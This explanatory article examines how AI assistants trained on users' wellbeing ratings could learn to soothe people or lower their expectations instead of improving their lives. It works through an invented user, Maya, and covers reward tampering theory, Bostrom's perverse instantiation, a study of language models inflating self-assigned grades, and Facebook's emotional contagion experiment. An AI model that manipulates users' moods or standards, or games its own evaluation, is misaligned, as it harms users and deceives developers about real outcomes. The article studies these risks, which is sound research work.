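# AI assistants that make people feel content instead of improving their lives

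## What does it mean to make someone content without improving their life?

Human-side wireheading is a rise in a person's measured wellbeing that comes from changing how the person feels, or what they expect of life, without changing the life itself. The idea comes from work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). It applies above all to conversational assistants such as ChatGPT, to which people now bring questions about jobs, debts, marriages and low moods. To train an assistant to raise its users' wellbeing, a company needs a *wellbeing signal*, a measurement that stands for how well a user is doing, such as a survey answer, a rating or the mood that software detects in a message. Most of these signals depend on what users say or show about their feelings, so they rise when a life improves, but also when comfort, flattery or lowered expectations make the same life seem better.

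### Reward and the wellbeing signal

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical score called a *reward*, and comes to favour the actions that score well. A chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, which matches its makers' aim because they only want it to win. Nobody has a rule like that for good conversation, so developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare candidate replies and mark the one they prefer, and training makes similar replies more likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) grant in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that this works well when a rater can judge success on the spot, for example whether a piece of code runs. Advice about how to live is harder to judge, because the reply a person wants to hear is often not the one that would serve them.

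A developer could train an assistant on a measure of users' wellbeing instead of raters' preferences. For example, the developer could ask users to rate their lives before and after a month with the assistant and use the difference as the reward. Training would then favour whatever kind of conversation preceded the largest increases in these ratings.

Maya, an invented user, works unpaid overtime, owes money and rates her life 4 out of 10. An assistant could help her look for another job by going over her CV, finding vacancies and rehearsing an interview. Or it could help her mind her present job less by listening in the evenings, reminding her that many people have it worse and suggesting that work doesn't have to matter so much. If she rates her life 7 at the end of the month in either case, the reward is the same rise of 7 − 4 = 3, although only the first kind of help has left her with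 better hours and a shrinking debt.

Comfort can also raise Maya's rating the same night, whereas a job search brings rejections and tired evenings that might lower it to 3 before it climbs. A developer who collects ratings at the end of each conversation would therefore see the comforting assistant do better, week after week.

Helping someone mind a bad job less is not harmful in itself. If Maya has no other job within reach, it may be the best help available, and much ordinary kindness takes this form. The problem is that the developer treats her score of 7 as evidence of how her life is going.

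### What a wellbeing survey measures

A wellbeing survey may be taken to measure three different things, and understanding the problem depends on distinguishing them. *Affect* is how a person feels, usually at a particular time. *Life satisfaction* is a person's judgement of their life as a whole. *Life conditions* are the facts of a person's life other than these two, such as health, work, money, relationships and abilities. Affect and life satisfaction together make up *felt contentment*.

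The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), a set of guidelines that national statistics offices use, makes much the same distinctions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adds a third subjective component, the sense that what one does is worthwhile. It treats all three as only one part of wellbeing, alongside income, health, skills, safety and social connections.

Researchers measure the subjective part with a few standard instruments. The mood item and the satisfaction question below come from the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025). The psychologist Hadley Cantril devised the ladder, and Ed Diener and colleagues published the Satisfaction with Life Scale in 1985. The last row is a factual question, included for contrast.

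| Instrument | Sample item | Form of answer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood scale | How you felt yesterday: "How about worried?" | 0 (not at all) to 10 (all of the time) | Affect |
| Life satisfaction question | "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" | 0 to 10 | Life satisfaction |
| Cantril ladder | If the top step is the best possible life for you and the bottom step the worst, which step are you on? | Step 0 to step 10 | Life satisfaction |
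| Satisfaction with Life Scale | "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" | Agreement from 1 to 7, on five statements | Life satisfaction |
| Question of fact | How many unpaid hours did you work last week? | Hours | Life conditions |

On all three instruments for life satisfaction, people rate their lives against a measure of their own. The ladder shows this most clearly, since its top step is the best possible life *for you*. If Maya's idea of the best possible life becomes more modest, she moves up the ladder even though her life hasn't changed. Here, *standards* means the measure a person uses to judge their own life.

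People can report their life conditions as well as how content they feel. Maya, for example, would answer the question about unpaid hours herself. The OECD makes the same point about income, an observable fact that people often report themselves. Consoling Maya would change her satisfaction with her job a good deal but her count of unpaid hours hardly at all.

Some warnings in the OECD guidelines matter more for an assistant than for a census. The guidelines advise against using their mood questions in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people, because any one person may have had an unusual day yesterday. An assistant that infers mood from messages is judging a single person, who may write mainly on bad evenings. The guidelines also recommend asking about life satisfaction near the start of an interview, and not straight after questions on health or household finances, since those can frame the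 answer. If a question about money can change the score, a month of sympathetic conversation presumably can too. The guidelines count any score of 4 or below as "low life satisfaction". Maya's score is 4, so a rise of one point would mean she no longer counted as having low life satisfaction.

Felt contentment is still a reasonable measure. The OECD cites research linking life satisfaction and positive mood to better health, schooling and employment years later. Dissatisfaction may also help people leave bad situations, since job dissatisfaction predicts quitting and marital dissatisfaction predicts divorce. Maya's 4 is good evidence that something is wrong, and the dissatisfaction it reflects may help her get out. These correlations come from populations in which no trained system was influencing people's answers, and they could weaken once one is.

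### From the rat's lever to the conversation

The word *wireheading* goes back to experiments on rats at McGill University in Montreal in the early 1950s. James Olds, a psychologist with almost no surgical experience, tried to place an electrode in a rat's midbrain. *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015) reports that an X-ray showed the tip well forward of its target. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, reprints Olds's account of what followed. Whenever the rat went to one corner of its box, Olds sent a mild current into its brain, and the rat kept going back. He then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat on a T-shaped platform with mash in both arms. The rat received the current halfway down the right arm. It stopped there every time and never went on to the food.

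Olds next gave a rat a lever that switched on the current. After two to five minutes of learning, it pressed about once every five seconds. When he cut the current half an hour later, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. He later recorded 2,000 presses an hour when stimulating some regions of the hypothalamus, a structure deep in the brain. According to Norgren, the lever test was meant to persuade other psychologists, who at the time equated reinforcement with reward and reward with pleasure. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the lever results.

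Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where much early discussion of AI safety took place, use "wireheading" more broadly. GreaterWrong's *Wireheading*, a copy of the forum's wiki entry, applies the word to any method that maximises a good feeling directly but fails to bring about what people value, such as cocaine or gambling. It also raises the worry that an AI given a simple instruction to increase human happiness might wirehead people, perhaps without their consent. AI researchers also use the word for a system that interferes with its own reward, which is one form of *reward tampering*.

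According to the same entry, there is some evidence that reward and pleasure are distinct, so the current may have made the rat want more current without making it happy. Similarly, a user may keep coming back to an assistant without being content, so a developer who counts visits is measuring neither the user's contentment nor any improvement in their life.

The human-side version differs from Olds's box in two respects. Conversation replaces the electrode, and the reward no longer goes to the subject whose feelings change. The rat received the current itself when it pressed the lever, whereas Maya's feelings change when the assistant talks to her, and the reward is used to train the assistant. She never chose this arrangement and is unlikely to notice it, because the conversation seems kind and her friends console her in much the same words. The effect may also outlast the conversation.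 The rat gave up within a few presses once the current stopped, and a soothed mood may fade about as fast, but if Maya has come to expect less from work, she could go on expecting less long after she has closed the app. Whether a life of such contentment lacks anything is an old philosophical question, best known from Robert Nozick's thought experiment of an "experience machine" that supplies any experience one likes.

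### Proposals to train for long-term wellbeing

More than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month, according to a count cited in *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026). Several groups now want developers to deliberately train assistants for wellbeing. "Alignment", in the titles of their papers, is the field's word for making AI systems pursue what people actually want or need.

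Anderson and colleagues call on companies to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode optimised for long-term wellbeing. They define wellbeing as the extent to which a conversation supports a person's longer-term functioning and life outcomes, rather than as mood. They observe that a woman in labour may be in great pain yet extremely happy, and that a smoker may enjoy a cigarette while despising the habit. Users who agreed would answer follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate the assistant, and would train on them only where researchers had validated them. The outcomes they list include less regret, greater clarity, progress toward goals, better self-regulation and better relationships. For studies of whole groups, they suggest the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, a questionnaire on positive emotion,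 engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment.

Answers that arrive weeks late are too sparse to train on easily, so three substitutes have been proposed, each more expensive than the last. Developers could score single replies for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty. They could train a model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out. Or they could compare whole courses of conversation and prefer those that end in lower regret. One example is a person who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Replying "They're probably just busy" is harmless on any given evening, but weeks of such replies can delay an honest look at the situation.

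Anderson and colleagues respond to the objection that follow-ups would be noisy and invasive by arguing that engagement and retention figures already shape people's lives without any audit, and that the new measurements should be voluntary and minimal. In response to the charge of paternalism, they propose letting users choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach. The assistant would briefly explain why whenever it pushed back, and users could overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people.

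In Maya's case, the delay helps against comfort that wears off overnight. It helps less if she has lowered her standards, because that change would still be there three weeks later and would raise her score on the Satisfaction with Life Scale. The follow-up might also come at the low point of her job search. Progress toward goals looks like the better test, but the result depends heavily on which goals count. Consolation would show up as no progress toward the goal she stated at the outset, leaving her job, but if the test uses the goals she reports at the follow-up, she may no longer have any that she is failing to meet.

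*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), from Google Research and Google DeepMind, calls the underlying fault *alignment myopia*, a narrow focus on users' immediate preferences with too little attention to longer-term consequences. It compares near-term value with long-term risk in four areas: thinking, social life, emotion, and identity and agency. In the emotional area, for instance, an assistant can relieve anxiety or loneliness at any hour, but users risk becoming dependent on it and less tolerant of real conflict. The paper synthesizes other people's studies, which vary greatly in strength, and acknowledges that training on short-term preferences is not the only cause of the harms it lists.

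Denton and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that when people take their distress to a private assistant, a community may lose the shared emotional pressure that leads to collective action. If everyone in Maya's office complained to one another about the overtime, someone might take it to the manager, but if an assistant calms each of them separately, the employer won't hear about the problem.

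They also draw a lesson from recommender systems, the software that chooses what appears in a feed. Companies first optimized these systems for clicks, then for "long-term value", which mostly meant retention and sustained engagement. Increasing these can leave addiction and weakened relationships untouched or make them worse. So a longer *horizon*, meaning that training counts rewards from further into the future, is not enough if the rewards still measure the wrong thing. A better measure is hard to get. Diary studies and panels that follow people for months do not scale well, and it is difficult to trace a change in someone's life to a particular model behavior when so much else affects it. Results also tend to come in after the developers have finished the model.

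Laukkonen and colleagues, whose affiliations include Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, define positive alignment as the development of AI that stays safe and also actively supports human flourishing, in ways that users help to shape. They point out that people may prefer flattery to truth and quick answers to understanding, so a system that satisfies preferences can work against its users. They call for long-term studies of whether an assistant serves as "a scaffold for growth or a crutch". These studies would combine what people report with what researchers observe, and look beyond passing emotional states to autonomy, mastery of skills and resilience.

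Such studies are slow, so they also use short-term stand-ins, including changes in a user's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others. These are still feelings, and an assistant could raise Maya's sense of competence by praising her. A more reliable stand-in is whether the assistant helps a user finish a task while building the skills to do it alone next time. Maya could show she had built those skills by writing her next job application without help.

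They are also wary of paternalism, and distinguish a system that users authorise to hold them to their own deeper goals from one that sets those goals for them. By that standard, if Maya plainly asked for help minding her job less, her request would carry weight. It would carry less if the assistant had spent months recommending that she mind her job less.

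## Why would an assistant rewarded for wellbeing change the person instead of the person's life?

Training an assistant on Maya's ratings can lead it to spend months advising her to be less bothered by her job, even if no one at the company that built it wants that.

Call her rating W, and write it as a function of three inputs, W = f(C, M, S). C stands for her life conditions, M for her mood when she answers, and S for her standards. A better job raises C, a kind conversation raises M, and either one raises W. Standards work the other way round: when Maya expects less of life, S falls and W rises. For small changes,

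ΔW ≈ a·ΔC + b·ΔM − c·ΔS,

where Δ means "the change in" and a, b and c are positive numbers for how strongly her rating responds to each input. The developer cares about the first term. The reward, however, is the total, so training strengthens whatever raises the total, no matter which term the rise comes from.

Which term changes most depends on what the assistant can influence. It acts through text, which can affect Maya's mood the same evening. For her job to improve, the assistant has to persuade her to apply, an employer has to read the application, and no stronger candidate can turn up. Any of these steps can fail, and the assistant has no control over most of them. So even if a new job would raise Maya's rating far more than a good evening would (a much larger than b), a month of conversation may change M and S a lot and C very little.

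An assistant can learn to change the person without any plan to do so, because training reinforces whatever earned more reward. Suppose an early version consoles some users and sends others to job listings, more or less at random. If the consoled users rate their lives higher a month later than the others do, the next version will console more often.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) formalises the gap between the total and what the developer wanted. It distinguishes the inner reward, which is the true value of a situation, from the observed reward, which may be distorted. A chess program earns an inner reward of 1 for a win, but if it altered its own sensor to always read 1, its observed reward would be 1 even when it lost. A reinforcement learner maximises the observed reward, whereas what the paper calls a utility agent maximises the value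 of the board position and so would gain nothing by altering the sensor. A footnote adds that a reinforcement learner would enter Nozick's experience machine and a utility agent would not.

In Maya's case, her own judgement is distorted, which is harder to identify than a broken sensor. People are entitled to change their minds about what they want from work, and if Maya's rating rises because she has thought it over, the rating isn't distorted.

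### The two paths to the reward

Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw such situations as *causal influence diagrams*. A square stands for a decision, a circle for something in the world, a diamond for the reward, and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Maya's diagram would start with a square for the assistant's reply. One arrow runs from it to a circle for her life conditions, and another to a circle for her mood and standards. Both circles have arrows to her report, and an arrow runs from her report to the reward. That makes two paths:

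- reply → life conditions → report → reward
- reply → mood and standards → report → reward

There is also an arrow from life conditions to mood, because a better job would cheer Maya up. Real help can therefore improve her mood, and the path to worry about is the one where the assistant raises it without improving her life.

Everitt and Hutter infer an agent's incentives from the arrows in a causal diagram. An agent can influence only what lies downstream of its decisions, and it gains only by influencing what lies upstream of its reward. It therefore has both the means and an incentive to change anything on a path from its decisions to its reward. Maya's mood and standards lie on such a path, but so do her life conditions. The arrows alone don't show that changing her life is help and changing her mood or standards is cheating. That distinction depends only on the developer's purpose, which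 isn't part of the reward.

The same method shows when an assistant has reason only to learn about a person. Suppose the assistant asks Maya how an interview went, and her answer affects the reward only by improving its later advice. The assistant then benefits from an accurate answer, whether or not it is cheerful. If software also scores the mood of her messages, her answer affects the reward directly, and the assistant gains from a cheerful one. A company that infers wellbeing from ordinary conversation therefore gives its assistant an incentive to influence everything the user types.

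However, it is often unclear what the circles in the diagram should be, and a person's beliefs and preferences don't separate cleanly, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. Maya's confidence, for example, is partly a feeling, which praise can raise, and partly an ability that she needs in interviews.

### Feedback tampering

Everitt and Hutter distinguish two ways for a system to collect reward without doing its task. In *reward gaming*, it exploits a mistake in how the reward is set up. In *reward tampering*, it changes the process that produces the reward. An assistant that learned to send Maya her survey on Friday evenings would be gaming the reward, since her opinions would stay the same. Talking her out of wanting a better job would be tampering, because it would change the opinions that produce the reward.

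They divide reward tampering by what the agent interferes with. The examples in the last column apply their types to Maya's assistant.

| Type | What the agent changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function tampering | The rule that turns information into reward | The assistant edits the code that scores Maya's survey |
| Feedback tampering | The feedback that people give, for instance by influencing them | The assistant persuades Maya to expect less, and she rates her life higher |
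| Input tampering | The information that reaches the rule | The assistant gets Maya to use cheerful emoji, which the mood detector counts as happiness |

Human-side wireheading belongs in the middle row. Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that may "manipulate the user to give feedback that boosts agent reward but not user utility". In their case the feedback trains a separate reward function, whereas Maya's rating is itself the reward, but the incentive is the same.

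Their general account of tampering fits lowered standards well. They write that an agent normally changes reality to match its objective, while a tampering agent changes the objective to match reality. In their example, a small grid world, the agent should push diamonds but not rocks into a goal area. Certain tiles switch whether rocks and diamonds count for or against it. The best strategy for an ordinary reinforcement learner is to set the switches so that both count in its favour, then push both into the goal area. An assistant that lowers Maya's standards does something similar, because her overtime and debt remain but no longer count against her life.

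Cheering a user up for an evening is a less clear case of tampering with her feedback. It changes her feedback, but it only counts as tampering if it doesn't benefit her, and a pleasant evening usually has some benefit. The problem is that the assistant is rewarded as much as if it had improved her whole life.

### An incentive without an intention

This can happen without the assistant wanting anything. Carroll and colleagues distinguish incentive from intent. On their informal definition, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward it receives during training. Intent requires the system to go through something like reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves an objective. An assistant could become more consoling through thousands of small adjustments without representing that consoled users give higher ratings. The researchers add that talk of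 a system's intent does not relieve its designers of responsibility.

An incentive also doesn't guarantee the behaviour. According to Carroll and colleagues, a system may fail to act on an incentive because it had too little data or training, lacked the capacity, or settled on another strategy that was good enough. A language model can also manipulate people when its reward doesn't encourage it, because it learned from human writing that contains manipulation. So the diagram shows which behaviour training encourages, but experiments are needed to find out how much trained models actually do it.

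### Maya's ratings, worked through

Take some illustrative numbers. Maya rates her life 4. One assistant helps her look for a job, and has a 30% chance of finding her one that would make her rate her life 7. If it fails, she stays at 4. Averaged over many people in her position, the rating is

0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.9.

Another assistant soothes her, which reliably brings her to 5.2. At the end of the month soothing scores 0.3 higher, so training favours it. Soothing is also rewarded in nearly every conversation, which makes it easier to learn than a strategy that is rewarded three times in ten.

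The company could wait and ask again later. What happens then depends on how the soothing worked.

| Strategy | Rating at the end of the month | Rating at a later follow-up | Her life by her original standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job help | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Soothing that lifts her mood | 5.2 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Soothing that lowers her standards | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4 |

The follow-up therefore corrects the reward only where the comfort has faded. Even so, the table makes a favorable assumption about job help, that a new job stays as satisfying as it was in the first weeks. If satisfaction with the job fell from 7 to 6, the average would drop to 4.6, which is still above the average for faded comfort but further below the average for lowered standards.

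The outcome also depends on her probability of success, p. Job help averages 4 + 3p, so it overtakes soothing at the end of the month only if p is above 0.4. Once the comfort has faded to 4.3, job help does better if p is above 0.1.

An assistant that both soothes Maya and helps her look for a job can earn more reward than one that only helps, even if it leaves her worse off by her original standards. Suppose soothing adds 1.2 to her survey rating whether or not she finds a job. If it had no other effect, it would raise her average rating from 4.9 to 6.1. But a person who minds her job less may send off fewer applications. If soothing cuts her chance of a new job from 30% to 20%, she averages 5.8 on the survey, which is still above 4.9, but only 4.6 by her original standards. A reviewer who read the conversations might miss the problem, because they would contain plenty of help with her CV.

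### Hibbard's happy faces and Bostrom's electrodes

Researchers proposed rewarding machines for human happiness, and then found the flaw in the idea, long before people turned to chatbots for comfort. *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) suggested first building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce the machines' behaviour. Hibbard thought of this as giving the machines love for all humans.

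Hibbard's proposal was more careful than its critics' versions of it. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness, along with "quality of life measures, such as health and wealth", and use those predictions as values. Hibbard warned against reducing the values to a single number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. Including health and wealth would have tied part of the reward to people's life conditions, but the machine would still have had an incentive to change the people themselves, because any extra happiness it produced that way would have counted.

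One critic asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard (2006) replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which tiny pictures would not fool. This is a fair answer to input tampering but not to feedback tampering, because a perfect recogniser would correctly detect happiness in a person the machine had altered to be happy.

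In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) concedes that his 2001 proposal may cause AI systems to alter humans to increase their expressions of happiness, which he calls another form of wireheading. An illustration shows a machine that earns reward by helping a man with his work, then operates on the man's brain so that it gets the reward whether or not it helps. Hibbard's solution is to judge future outcomes by the values people hold now, before the machine can change them. The last column of the table above applies this approach to Maya's case.

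The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the problem widely known. In an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines an AI with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can only do this in roughly the intended way, by giving useful answers, having a delightful personality and making money. Its results improve as it becomes more capable, until it is intelligent enough to see that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and reliably. The AI has the same goal throughout but gains new ways to achieve it, so good behaviour from a weak system is poor evidence of how a strong one will behave.

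In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this kind of failure *perverse instantiation*. John Danaher, in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, explains it using the example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile. Telling jokes is laborious, and paralysing everyone's facial muscles into a grin is much more efficient. If the programmers forbid direct interference with the muscles, the AI can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, describes the AI as bypassing the parts of the world that usually make people happy.

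Bostrom grants that an intelligent machine might know what its makers meant, but its final goal would still be to make people happy, and it would care about their meaning only insofar as this helped. The same problem can arise with present assistants, which have no trouble understanding what people mean. Maya's assistant could explain clearly why consolation is no substitute for a better job, even if training on her ratings had made consolation its usual reply.

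Danaher warns that accepting some of Bostrom's assumptions has drawbacks, especially the assumption that an AI would hide its intentions until it was too strong to stop. Human-side wireheading, in which an assistant changes only how a person feels, depends on none of these assumptions. It doesn't require superintelligence or surgery, only a conversation that can raise a person's wellbeing rating more easily than it can improve their life.

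### Models that mark their own work

Some evidence for the general mechanism comes from AI systems that tamper with their own measurements, with nobody's feelings involved. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. In one condition, an outside measure of success set the reward. In another, each model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the grade was the reward.

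When Llama's reward was the grade it gave its own summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. Accuracy was about 0.20 when the grading was external. The models' grades for their summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 even when the grades didn't affect the reward, and by about 0.92 when they did. The models were already overconfident, and making the grade the reward added roughly 0.37 to the gap. For film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the gap under self-grading was only about 0.20. Advice about how to live is closer to summarising than to arithmetic in how clear the right answer is, so it probably leaves plenty of room for inflated grades.

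Mistral behaved more like the assistant that both helps and soothes. It kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat doing the task and manipulating the measure as two sources of reward that add up.

The paper also proves a short result about when manipulation is the best strategy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. The proof assumes that manipulation always earns 1, that honest work earns at most some r < 1 on average, and that the agent can manipulate at any time. Manipulating at every step then earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). One step of honest work followed by the best possible future earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by 1 − r. The agent therefore earns the most by manipulating at once, however much it values the future.

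A model that writes its own grade meets these assumptions, since it can write down a 1 at any time. Maya's assistant doesn't meet them, because soothing raises her only to 5.2, far below 10, and may stop working. For her, the outcome depends on the actual numbers. The experiment is also limited, as its researchers acknowledge, because the models are small and choosing a high number is about the simplest manipulation there is. It shows that ordinary training will find a shortcut that easy, but not how readily training would find one that works by changing another person.

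### Does every signal that the assistant can influence have this flaw?

A reward signal encourages a system to corrupt it only if the system can raise the signal without improving what it is meant to measure. People sometimes overstate the argument by claiming that any signal a system can influence will reward it for corrupting the signal. But a system must be able to influence a reward for it to be useful. If job help could never change a rating, the rating couldn't be used to train an assistant to give better job help.

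Even a second feedback path isn't always enough, because an agent may be able to influence all of its feedback. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) show in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL* that a "decoupled" way of collecting approval can remove the incentive to do so. Their guarantee covers what they call a natural class of ways feedback can go wrong, and they tested the method in simulated 3D environments, not on people.

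Changing the person is not always a fault. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that learns what order to set maths exercises in. The system has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't do so. Similarly, someone who asks an assistant for help with a fear of flying wants their feelings to change.

Even when an assistant could raise its reward by changing the person in a harmful way, its incentive to do so depends on how hard that is. Carroll and colleagues observe that a system with little effect on people will probably have no incentive to change them, because doing so is impossible or not worth the effort, while a system that can influence people easily often will. Everitt and Hutter note that an agent has no reason to tamper with a reward function that already gives every state the maximum. By the same logic, an assistant has nothing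 to gain from changing a user who gives the top rating whatever happens.

Soothing can also lower the assistant's reward. Maya might notice that the assistant changes the subject whenever she mentions her manager, feel patronised, and rate her month a 3. Everitt and Hutter describe a subtler problem. When an agent relies on the same observations that determine its reward, corrupting them deprives it of information it needs. An assistant that taught Maya to answer "fine" to everything would no longer know which jobs to suggest. This deters the assistant only if good suggestions would bring it more reward than soothing does, and not at all if it can learn about her work in another way, such as from her calendar.

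Sometimes improving the person's life is the easier way to earn the reward. Suppose Maya were entitled to a tax refund that would clear her debt, and the claim took one evening and succeeded 80% of the time. If clearing the debt also took her to 7, help would average 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.4, compared with 5.2 for sympathy, so an assistant trained on ratings would learn to help with the form. For many everyday problems, such as a confusing bill or a missed deadline, the reward probably matches the developer's aim in this way.

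The reward and a person's original standards favour different actions when a problem is slow or uncertain to fix. If a woman has no chance of another job, soothing her is the right choice, and the reward favours it. If she has a 30% chance, that chance is worth 0.9 points on average by her original standards, but the reward still favours soothing her.

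## Can a platform or a chatbot change how large numbers of people feel?

The numbers for Maya depend on an assistant being able to reliably raise her rating by 1.2 points in a month just by talking to her. If software can barely change how people feel, the incentive to soothe them would have little effect. The best-known attempt to find out took place on Facebook, which did not ask the participants for permission.

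### A week of edited News Feeds

Facebook's News Feed shows users their friends' posts when they open the site. Friends write more than anyone can read, so an algorithm picks which posts to show. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) experimented with this selection on 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. Kramer worked at Facebook, and Hancock was a professor at Cornell University.

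The experiment ran from 11 to 18 January 2012. Software called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) classified the posts by checking them against lists of emotional words. A post counted as positive if it contained at least one word from the positive list, and as negative if it contained at least one from the negative list. By this test, 46.8% of posts were positive and 22.4% were negative.

Facebook held back some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Each time the feed loaded, a post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID number. An omitted post could appear the next time the feed loaded, and it stayed on the friend's own page throughout. Each group had its own control group, for whom Facebook left out a matching number of posts at random. For example, users who lost 10% of positive posts had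 to be compared with users who lost 4.68% of all posts, because 46.8% of posts were positive.

The researchers then counted the emotional words in the participants' own status updates that week. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted something, and together they wrote some 122 million words. The table shows how the percentages of positive and negative words differed from the control group's.

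| What Facebook held back | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive posts | −0.1 points (d = 0.02) | +0.04 points (d = 0.001) |
| Negative posts | +0.06 points (d = 0.008) | −0.07 points (d = 0.02) |

The letter d stands for the difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. An effect of 0.02 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. A drop of 0.1 percentage points is one word in a thousand. The average participant wrote about 200 words that week, so holding back positive posts led to roughly one fewer positive word for every five people.

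Kramer and his co-authors concluded that emotions spread between people through text alone, without direct conversation. They also took the result as evidence against the theory that friends' good news makes people feel worse by comparison. They granted that the effects were small, but argued that even d = 0.001 "at Facebook's scale is not negligible", since in early 2013 it would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. The 0.001 is probably a misprint, because the test statistic printed beside it implies about 0.01, while the other three effect sizes match their test statistics.

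On a site with enough users, mood changes too small for anyone to notice add up to a large total, though whether that total amounts to a harm is debatable. Scale more clearly helps a company detect small effects. With 155,000 people in each group, chance alone typically produces differences of about 0.004 standard deviations, so an effect of 0.02 stands out. A company that compared two versions of a feed or chatbot on that many users could pick the one with the better mood score, even if no user could tell the versions apart.

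### Do emotional words track emotions?

Kramer and colleagues did not ask participants how they felt. They relied on LIWC because, they wrote, it correlates with self-reported and physiological measures of wellbeing. In a Berkeley doctoral dissertation, *Emotion in Social Media*, Panger (2017) checked the studies they cited for this claim and found little support. One led back to a preliminary analysis by Kramer himself, in which LIWC scores of Facebook posts had only a low correlation with life satisfaction. In another, LIWC could not distinguish groups conveying negative emotion from groups conveying none.

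Word lists can also score a text wrongly. Panger describes a website that uses a similar list to score the happiness of Twitter. The score hit a low point around the finale of the television series *Lost* in May 2010, perhaps because "lost" counts as an unhappy word.

Panger also had 344 Facebook users and 352 Twitter users report their emotions during the day for a week and rate the emotional content of their latest posts. Their ratings correlated weakly to moderately with how they had been feeling, but the correlation disappeared when LIWC scored the posts instead. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, found much the same across four studies of young adults. The emotional words people used on Facebook neither predicted their reported feelings nor followed from them, although human judges who read the posts could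 predict those feelings. *Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* (2015), a study of 515 Facebook and 448 Twitter users, found very weak correlations, between 0.1 and 0.2. Part of the reason may be that researchers first tested LIWC on diaries and other long personal writing, as HIIG's *All the world's a laboratory* points out, while a status update is often a single line.

The Facebook result was not an accident, even though the measure was poor, because the groups were random and the difference in their words was real. But the poor measure leaves the cause open. People may have felt worse when they saw fewer cheerful posts, copied the tone around them, or felt that a cheerful post would be out of place. Kramer and colleagues had already argued that copying could not fully explain the result, because people who saw fewer positive posts also wrote more negative words.

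Panger argues that the design itself could produce this pattern, because removing positive posts makes negative ones a larger share of what remains. If Facebook removed half the positive posts from a feed, the negative share would rise from 22.4% to about 29%, so users would have more negative posts to copy. (This assumes that no post is both positive and negative. Kramer told Panger by email that some were, but did not know how many.) The same flaw weakens the conclusion about envy, since people who saw more good news also saw less bad news, which could have hidden any ill effect. People who envy a friend are also unlikely to say so on Facebook.

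The experiment therefore shows that Facebook could slightly change the words people wrote by changing the posts they saw. It doesn't show whether anyone's mood changed, or for how long. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used the weather instead of an edited feed. It found that rain changed the emotional content of people's updates and of their friends' updates in cities where it wasn't raining. This method separates influence from shared circumstances, but it also measures words rather than mood. When Panger asked people how they felt while browsing, their answers gave little support to contagion. Emotions that were over-represented in posts did not tend to show up in the people reading them, who mostly reported winding down.

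The gap between words and moods is what an assistant would exploit if it got Maya to use cheerful emoji.

### The argument over consent

The paper caused an uproar when it appeared in June 2014. It stated that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened an account. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the project fell outside the university's human research protection programme because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes.

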